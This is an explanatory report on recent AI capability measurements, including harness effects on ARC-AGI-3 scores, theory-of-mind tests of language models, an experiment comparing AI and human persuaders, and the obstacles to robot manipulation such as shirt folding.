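The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and tools during a test. OpenAI had pointed this out in July after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Like other reasoning models, Sol writes private working notes before it acts. The official harness deleted these notes after every move, so Sol had only a record of its moves with brief comments and had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

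OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced only a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different sets of games. Official scores come from a non-public set, on which Sol had done worse even with the same harness.

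Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and the developer did not create them for this test. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. The Decoder describes an earlier experiment with Duke University that shows why. Using a harness written by hand by people who had already learned one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

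The foundation now tests models in both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and total costs (to the nearest hundred dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
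|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort greatly affects the Standard scores but barely changes the Provider Adapter scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in its best Standard result. The better results also cost less, because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

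Only the Standard scores are comparable over time, because every company's model uses the same interface. Many news reports, including one by The Next Web, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software. The Standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. But when the foundation tested Opus 4.8, it changed the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The better prompt may account for some of the later gains.

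Other companies caught up within weeks. The foundation's table lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The table doesn't give the harness for each entry, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. The table's 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the October and November scores are probably comparable to the 99.9% rather than the 62.7%.

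Smaller models are still far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap in July, scoring 92.5% and 7.8%. A model can evidently be good at finding the rule in a finished set of examples but bad at finding it by exploring, at least when it has to manage its own notes.

### Sight, learning and memory

ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests a model's vision, although it looks like a visual test to the people who take it. After each action, the model receives the new frame as text, with characters in place of coloured squares. No image encoder is involved, so a model could score 100% and still misread a clock. Models can play some games from pictures alone. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* that way, but players have written about that game for two decades, and a model's training data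 will have included plenty of their advice.

The benchmark does measure how much a model learns from each action. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to its own compact, algebra-like shorthand, which recorded where the controls were, what they did and which steps to take in what order. This may be how it used so few actions.

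Astra also needed a great deal of computation. The non-public set has 55 games, so the maximum-effort run cost about $315 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but at roughly 20 times the price. In robotics or laboratory work, where every trial takes time and may break something, needing few trials could be well worth that cost.

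Some of the progress may reflect practice with this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, and could have trained it on similar games. The foundation credits better reasoning instead. Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, gives the practice explanation some support, because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning could not tell what Anthropic had trained on, and nobody has published a comparable check on Astra.

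The 99.9% score is due partly to the model, not only to the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out. The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next, and they would surely have done worse with only a few notes. The Provider Adapter is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, although the Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. The Standard harness also requires a separate skill, judging what will matter later and writing it down.

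Some evidence suggests that memory held back earlier models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's agent software. The model's official score is 30.16%. Strands reported the result for its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, a model from July could already discover the rules but kept forgetting them.

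In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change" in performance. ARC Prize considers Astra to have passed its test but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games come without instructions but are otherwise closed domains. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal that the software can check.

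## Can AI work out what other people think and want?

People are harder to predict than the ARC-AGI-3 games because people act on beliefs that may be false. Social inference means working out what other people believe, want or will do from their words and actions. Psychologists usually call the underlying ability theory of mind. The best language models can now nearly always state what a character in a short story believes, but they are less reliable at using that belief to predict what the character will do. They are still very good at changing people's minds in text conversations, where they have beaten champion debaters.

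### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test of social inference is a story that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. Most children answer correctly from the age of about four or five, while younger children tend to choose the box.

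Psychologists use false beliefs in these tests because true ones reveal very little about whether a child understands what someone else thinks. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could ignore Sally's beliefs, say where the marble was, and still be right. Saying where the marble is and saying where Sally thinks it is give different answers only when her belief is false.

A language model can also pass by reproducing a memorised answer. Psychologists have been writing about Sally and Anne for four decades, so the story is very likely in the training data of any large model. This possibility was central to a dispute that began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the dilemma he posed, which is that either the models have theory of mind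 or the tests that psychologists rely on don't measure it.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied that small changes to the stories reversed the results. One such change could be making Anne's box transparent, so that Sally would see the marble as soon as she returned. Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and give striking failures more weight than a good average score. That is sensible if the worry is that a model only recognises familiar stories. But people also misread altered stories, so a fair test needs human scores on the altered versions too.

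In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal language, although the tests had probably been in its training data. The same survey describes later work on Ullman's altered stories, in which many of the models' errors disappeared once the researchers stated the physical facts, such as that people can see into a transparent box. Some of the errors therefore came from misunderstanding the physical situation rather than from failing to reason about beliefs.

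### Will Mary pay for the mouldy crisps?

A model can also know what someone believes without using it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked three questions about each story:

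- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould, will pay, and is being reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers have added newer models since 2024, and these are some of the results:

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
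|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

The models often answered the second question as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it reasoned at length about the danger of snakes and gave the same answer, without considering that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

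The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main character is unaware in every story and a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the test, scored 91.8%, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" explains that more plausibly than insight into the characters. A tendency towards negative answers would also lower scores on the third question, where the right answer is always that the behaviour was reasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of that question with three models and never got a score above 30%, so the exact wording doesn't explain the low scores. The second question is still the cleanest measure.

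The human baseline is small, since people answered the three questions for only 50 of the stories. Their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did. The researchers had also kept only about a third of their original 3,600 stories, those that three annotators all judged valid, which makes the remaining stories easier for people to agree on.

Models do much better when reminded of what a character knows. When the prompt included Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the character knew, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. Models showed the same weakness on the car wash question, where they often had the relevant fact but didn't use it. However, a person rarely needs to be told to consider what Mary knows, and whoever writes the reminder has already done part of the reasoning.

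Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three small open models and several kinds of help. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding brief training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model worked examples instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Evidently, help that improves one use of a belief doesn't always improve the others.

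Their results also show how much these scores depend on method. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% on judgement for the same model, more than twice the 26.2% that Saxena and colleagues found before giving it any help. The two groups probably presented the questions or scored the answers differently. With a gap that large, it is unwise to read much into any single figure, including GPT-5's 40.0%.

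### Giving someone a false belief

A stricter test is to make the model act on its knowledge of other minds. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) in effect gives the model Anne's part in the story. The model receives a goal, such as making Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't talk to them. One solution is to put the clock in the cupboard while Olivia watches, send her out, and then move the clock. Harder goals involve several beliefs at once, or what one character believes about another's beliefs.

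The researchers also turned each goal into an ordinary story with questions about who believed what. These are the pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, calculated from their counts:

| | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
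| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |

Four of the models were about equally good at answering questions, but they differed greatly in their ability to produce the beliefs. GPT-5 would have ranked last of those four on a written test.

Forty people recruited online attempted the same tasks by clicking and dragging. On false beliefs, they did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But changing the setting, such as from a hotel to a military base, moved people's overall pass rate by only about one percentage point, compared with about five for GPT-5. The human sample excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, but participants had no special skill or strong reason to try hard. The characters in the tasks also went wherever they were sent, which real people don't.

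In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Google researchers Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested coordination instead. In their game, two models each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. A chef and a gardener might see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "house". If both know each other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "spade". If neither knows the other's, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either job.

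Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word one time in 16, or about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, scored 20% to 30% when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about what its partner knew.

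There are reasons to discount Gemini's lead. Gemini wrote the scenarios, and each model seems to have played with a copy of itself, so guessing its own preferences would often have been enough. Rocca and colleagues also report no human scores, and many people might well find the third situation confusing.

### AI against champion debaters

None of these tests involves a conversation with a real person, but recent experiments on persuasion do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

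In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

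| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It may have helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

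In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

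Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The setting also favoured the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type. The website blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas someone on a doorstep can shut the door. A £1 donation is also a much smaller decision than a vote or a large gift, so although the experiments are strong evidence about short text chats, they are weak evidence about persuasion elsewhere.

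### Does influence require understanding?

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner gave them false information.

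AI can persuade people without understanding them as a friend does. The researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, and that worked on people of many backgrounds and opinions. The human persuaders who relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. So AI's success at persuasion is poor evidence that it understands people that way.

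Volume can't be the whole explanation, though, because the slowed-down AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world. It must have chosen claims that suited the conversation about as well as they did, which probably takes some sense of what the other person thinks. A further experiment could test whether replying to the individual adds anything by comparing the AI with a fixed leaflet containing the same claims.

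Moravec placed social interaction beside locomotion among the last skills that computers would acquire. Short text exchanges no longer belong on that list. The best models match or beat ordinary people on several tests of inferring people's beliefs and producing beliefs in them, and they beat experts at persuasion. They still don't reliably notice, without a prompt, that another person's ignorance matters. *CogToM* (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, 46 types of test and found that their performance was uneven. Reading a face, or knowing when a friend wants to be left alone, may still be hard for machines, but none of these experiments measured those skills.

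## Why do robots lag behind software?

In September and October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well eight AI systems could control robots doing everyday jobs in offices, homes, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were built for robots and three were general models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had just solved 40 of 41 research-level mathematics problems. None completed more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task, such as picking things up or opening and closing them. Robot hardware is part of the reason, but much of the difficulty lies in controlling it, as folding a shirt shows.

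### Folding a shirt

*ViVa* (2026) describes the full task. A two-armed robot has 300 seconds to take a shirt from a basket, flatten it on a table, fold the sleeves and sides inwards, fold it again lengthwise and crosswise, and put it back in the basket.

The robot first has to work out from its camera images how the shirt is lying. A mug is rigid, so six numbers describe its pose, three for where it is and three for which way it is turned. Cloth can bend anywhere. Even a coarse description of a shirt, as a grid of 20 by 20 points, needs:

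20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 numbers

When a shirt is crumpled, most of those points are hidden, and a line in the image may be a hem or a crease. In Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare*, David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, says the challenge is the many folds that can form, not the fabric itself. Flattening the shirt helps only for a while. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a half-folded garment can look much like a crumpled one, so the robot sometimes starts flattening it again mid-fold.

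Next the robot has to choose where to grip the garment. *FoldNet++* (2026), which uses simulated T-shirts as training data, names a poor choice of grip as a typical problem. The choice matters most before the fling, a flick of both arms that spreads the cloth out. *Reactive In-Air Clothing Manipulation with Confidence-Aware Dense Correspondence and Visuotactile Affordance* (2025) describes a more cautious robot that estimates how confident it is about which part of the garment it sees, and whether it could grip the cloth there. If no point passes both tests, the robot turns the garment by 30 degrees and looks again.

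When the gripper closes on a shirt, it blocks the camera's view of the cloth between its fingers, so the robot may not be able to see whether it is holding one layer, two or none. The shirt slips if the robot squeezes too weakly, and pulling too hard drags the rest of the shirt out of place. The cautious robot has a touch sensor that detects whether fabric is between its fingers, but many robots have to judge this by sight.

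Slips are common enough that researchers build them into their scoring. In the towel-folding test in *FASTER* (2026), a robot that needs several attempts to grasp both sides earns half a point instead of one. *FoldBack* (2026) moves the robot back to a position from which it can try the grip again, and then repairs only part of the planned movement. Retrying is worth a lot. Suppose that a fold takes eight steps and each succeeds 95% of the time. The chance of finishing is:

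0.95⁸ = 66%

If the robot can repeat each failed step once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 98%. This works only if the failure leaves the shirt in a state the robot can recognise and fix. *FoldNet++* reports that most failures are temporary, but the cautious robot still got into some situations it couldn't recover from.

Training robots on data that targets their failures also helps. The *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* describes collecting new data aimed at the mistakes seen in testing, and over four versions the success rate rose from 0% to 35%, 50% and finally 75%. Each version had only 20 trials, so the last figure means 15 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 90%.

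### From camera images to motor commands

Older robots used separate programs for seeing, planning and moving. Most leading systems now use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in pictures and an instruction and produces motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence.

Their model has about 5 billion adjustable numbers. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model that could already interpret pictures and text, and another 860 million are in a smaller network that produces the movements. The model receives an instruction such as "peel vegetables", the positions of the robot's joints, and up to six recent frames from each of up to four cameras, but no touch data.

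The output is a list of 50 commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a list covers one second of movement. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a new list based on newer pictures. Computing that list takes time, and the training allows for a delay of up to 0.24 seconds. If the shirt slips just after the cameras have taken the pictures for the next list, the robot may carry on as if nothing had happened for:

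25 ÷ 50 + 0.24 = 0.74 seconds

The model learns mainly by imitating people who steer robots through a task by remote control. The network learns to predict their commands from the pictures. But people do the same job in different ways, and simple prediction can blend them into a movement that doesn't work. If half of them start with the left sleeve of a shirt and half with the right, a network that learned the average would reach for the middle. The movement network avoids this by refining random numbers, in five steps, into one plausible movement.

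Ai and colleagues also trained the model on videos of people, material from the web and robots' own attempts, including failed ones. To stop it from copying the failures, they labelled each attempt with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The model did worse when they left out these labels or the robots' own attempts. A second network can add pictures to the prompt of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which may show more clearly than words how to hold a door handle.

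The company tested shirt folding on a two-armed robot that had no laundry training. Its arms were longer and heavier than those in most of the training data, and it had to handle the cloth differently. It did as well as expert operators on their first attempts at steering the same robot. This is good evidence that the skill carried over from other machines, although a person's first attempt with an unfamiliar robot is a much lower standard than folding a shirt by hand.

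### New homes and new tasks

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier model from the same company in three real homes where it had not trained. Wheeled robots put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, mostly in two to five minutes, with ten trials per task. The paper says that the model could "consistently succeed" in each home. But its scores measure roughly the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes counts as about 50%, and an average of 80% could mean either that the robot finished four jobs out of five or that it never finished any.

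The model generally scored higher in mock homes when Black and colleagues trained it on data from more locations, which they varied from 3 to 104. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. Ai and colleagues later tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where it followed instructions of three to six steps much better than the company's previous models.

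The three-home test used new homes, but the model had trained on similar tidying jobs. Nguyen and colleagues changed the jobs as well. At 124 sites, evaluators made up tasks using whatever objects were there, wrote an instruction for each, and ran two systems one after the other without knowing which was which. They also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Across 5,699 comparisons, the robots completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10.

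The same team also measured the effect of practice. They chose 20 fixed tasks, five for each of four robots, and trained five robot models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. Each model had 25 attempts per task. One model, π0.5, completed 77.6% of its attempts on a cheap single arm, 84.0% on a research-grade arm and 93.6% on a pair of arms. No model completed any attempts on a walking humanoid.

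Even with practice, the models were good at surprisingly different things. One opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker pen in its holder. Another put the pen away 22 times out of 25 and never opened the drawer.

General AI models did slightly better than the specialised robot models on unpractised tasks. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further in 394, the robot model got further in 265, and the rest were ties. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 contain more knowledge about kitchens and offices than a robot model with a few billion adjustable numbers, yet their average lead was only 11 or 12 percentage points of progress. This suggests that a lack of general knowledge is not the main thing holding robots back.

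### Hands, speed, durability and reliability

*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists the technical obstacles to robots that can do most physical work, starting with hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (the separate ways its joints can bend). Some robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom, and some robotic fingertips contain thousands of sensors. But according to Newman, no robot hand comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Physical Intelligence's robots have only simple grippers with two parallel jaws.

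But poor hands can't explain most of the failures in the tests above. Nguyen and colleagues had people steer the robots to record 100 demonstrations of every practised task, including the humanoid's five. So the humanoid's body could do those five tasks with a person in control, and it failed only when a model controlled it. The operators had advantages, since they could presumably watch the scene with their own eyes and discard bad attempts. Better hands would still matter for finer work, such as sewing on a button, which a two-jaw gripper might not manage whoever controlled it.

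Speed is a separate problem. A robot that uses all 300 seconds in the *ViVa* test folds 12 shirts an hour. For this reason, Ai and colleagues count successes per hour as well as the success rate. π0.7 folded laundry faster than the company's earlier specialist models, but slow reactions are a bigger problem when a robot moves faster. A gripper moving at half a metre a second travels 37 centimetres in the 0.74 seconds that π0.7 may need to respond to a slip.

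Robots also wear out, and they break things. A touch sensor has to sit where the finger rubs against objects, and Newman reports that no company has yet made such tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use. Mistakes can also cut testing short. Nguyen and colleagues stopped one model's trials with a drawer after a single attempt, and another's with a microwave after nine, because continuing was unsafe.

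Reliability is the obstacle that is hardest to judge from short tests. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Rodney Brooks expects a robot technology to need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. A household robot that does 50 small jobs a day would fail about three times a day at π0.5's best success rate, 93.6%, and about once every 20 days at 99.9%. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the failures are, which could range from a crooked sleeve to a pan of hot oil on the floor.

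Proving such a rate takes many trials. A robot that works 99.9% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a tester needs roughly 3,000 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a robot is at least that good. Most robot tests are far smaller. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test that other laboratories can reproduce, one model folded a towel in all five attempts. A model that succeeds 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

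### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has put the gap between robot data and text at about 100,000 years, which is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that a large language model trains on. The figure is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, and that someone reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

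11 trillion ÷ 240 = 46 billion minutes, or about 87,000 years

Robot datasets are tiny by comparison. Black and colleagues' study used about 400 hours (17 days) of household data from mobile robots. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in simulated housework, supplies 1,950 hours (81 days) of human demonstrations.

Companies hope to close the gap with fleets of robots. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese company AgiBot has about 100 humanoids that people operate remotely for up to 17 hours a day. At that rate they would record:

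100 × 17 ÷ 24 = 71 years of data a year

They would need about 1,400 years to reach 100,000. If all of the roughly 10,000 robots AgiBot has built did the same, it would take 14 years.

But years are a poor unit for comparing the two kinds of data. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, while an hour of robot data contains several streams of video and tens of thousands of motor commands, much of it repetitive. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of practice as a language model needs of reading. π0.5 learned to tidy unfamiliar homes with 17 days of directly relevant data because it also trained on other sources, which supplied 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training. Goldberg's figure shows how scarce robot data are, but it isn't an estimate of how long robots will take to become useful.

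The usual reply is that simulation, video and robot fleets can supply what is missing, but the evidence for each is different. Simulation gives a robot unlimited practice at low cost, and *FoldNet++* shows that training with simulated T-shirts can help with real ones. However, the simulator must model friction, stretching and contact fairly accurately, or the robot learns habits that fail on real cloth.

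Videos show what people's hands do, but not how hard they press or which commands would make a robot's arm do the same. Black and colleagues tested a related source, pictures from the web with captions and questions. Leaving these out of the training data made no clear difference to how well the robot did household chores, but made it worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Leaving out data from other robots made it worse at both. Pictures seem to teach a robot what things are, but it still needs robot data to learn how to handle them.

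In *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Deepak Pathak, who runs the robot software company Skild AI, argues that whoever deploys robots first will win, because robots at work generate the data that improve them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but π0.7's gains from earlier robots' attempts support the mechanism. Starting a fleet is hard because few customers will pay for a robot that fails most of the time. Fleets are therefore likely to grow first around narrow, repeated jobs, and their data will mostly cover those jobs rather than the variety of a home.

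### Beyond demonstration videos

Newman warns that a company's robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts, filmed in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties and cut to make the robot look faster than it is. Tests with published rules are more informative, but people often misreport them too.

The best-known figure comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, which reports in its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". The robots were simulated. The figure is the winning team's 12.4% in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, whose tasks are realistic because researchers chose them by asking people what they wanted robots to do. The team scored 26% with partial credit. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the team's own account, adds that the model had almost solved some tasks but failed others in all ten trials.

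Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% on BEHAVIOR with 89.4% on RLBench, another set of manipulation tasks, and attributes the difference to unpredictable homes. But both benchmarks are simulations. RLBench's tasks are short, such as stacking objects, while BEHAVIOR's involve moving around a house for several minutes. The contrast is therefore better evidence about the effects of task length and complexity than about the difference between simulation and reality. Nguyen and colleagues' results are a better guide to how robots perform with real objects in real rooms.

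Public competitions make it harder to show only the best attempts. Newman watched only a handful of videos from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, and saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures. He noted that the events he saw don't test many of the difficulties on his list. Football shows steadier progress. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that 55 humanoid teams had entered that year's RoboCup, the main robot football competition, and that newer robots fall over less. He also said the annual match between the robots and the competition's trustees is getting "less easy" for the people.

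Factories should provide the strongest evidence, because a robot there has to work for months. Figure AI's Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 parts. That is about 26 hours a week and one part every 50 seconds. This shows that a humanoid can keep repeating one job for a long time. Stanford HAI's account omits how often the robot made mistakes or needed human help, and it cites no independent audit. Stanford HAI writes that humanoid companies mostly offer intended uses "in place of verified operational data".

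### Why backflips came before laundry

Some robots can do backflips but can't reliably put away a pen. Lichtenberg explains that a robot doing a backflip has to control only its own body, and nothing else touches it while it is in the air. Its makers know the weight and length of every part, and sensors in the joints measure how it is moving. A simulator can therefore predict the movement quite accurately. Handling a shirt is harder to simulate because friction and stiffness vary from one garment to the next.

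Walking involves contact with the ground, but floors vary much less than the contents of a laundry basket, and a walker can often correct a slightly misplaced foot with the next step. Success is also easy to check, because the robot either stays upright or falls. Engineers can let a simulated robot fall millions of times and keep whatever helps it stay upright. Biswas told AIhub that most modern humanoids walk using controllers trained this way before being transferred to a real robot, though he also gave better hardware some of the credit.

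Stairs and doors are harder than backflips because the robot has to keep correcting its movements by sight. When it handles objects, it also has to cope with unpredictable contact between its fingers and something whose weight, shape and slipperiness it doesn't know. Brooks traces this problem back to 1961, when Heinrich Ernst found it very hard to get a robot to manipulate objects with an arm and hand.

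Legs make handling objects even harder. Biswas points out that a robot with a stable, wheeled base can move a block mostly by controlling positions. A humanoid must also manage forces, speeds and accelerations to avoid falling over as it reaches. This may partly explain why the humanoid in Nguyen and colleagues' test completed nothing, while two arms on a trolley did well with the same number of demonstrations.

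Robots became good at walking before they were good at using hands, even though walking evolved long before hands did. This is another sign that a skill's evolutionary age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to build.

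## Do the gaps limit how capable AI can become?

Some researchers think the missing skills will limit AI's reasoning too. They argue that abstract thought depends on bodily and everyday understanding, so a system without these will eventually stall. That would matter even to a company that wants software or mathematical proofs and doesn't care whether a robot can put away a pen. The researchers disagree about what is missing. Melanie Mitchell emphasises the body, Yann LeCun the experience of watching the world, and Narayanan common-sense knowledge, whatever its source. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer could supply video or knowledge without building a robot.

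### Thought that depends on a body

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces overconfident forecasts to four fallacies:

- Progress on a narrow task, such as chess, is a step towards general intelligence.
- Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard things are hard.
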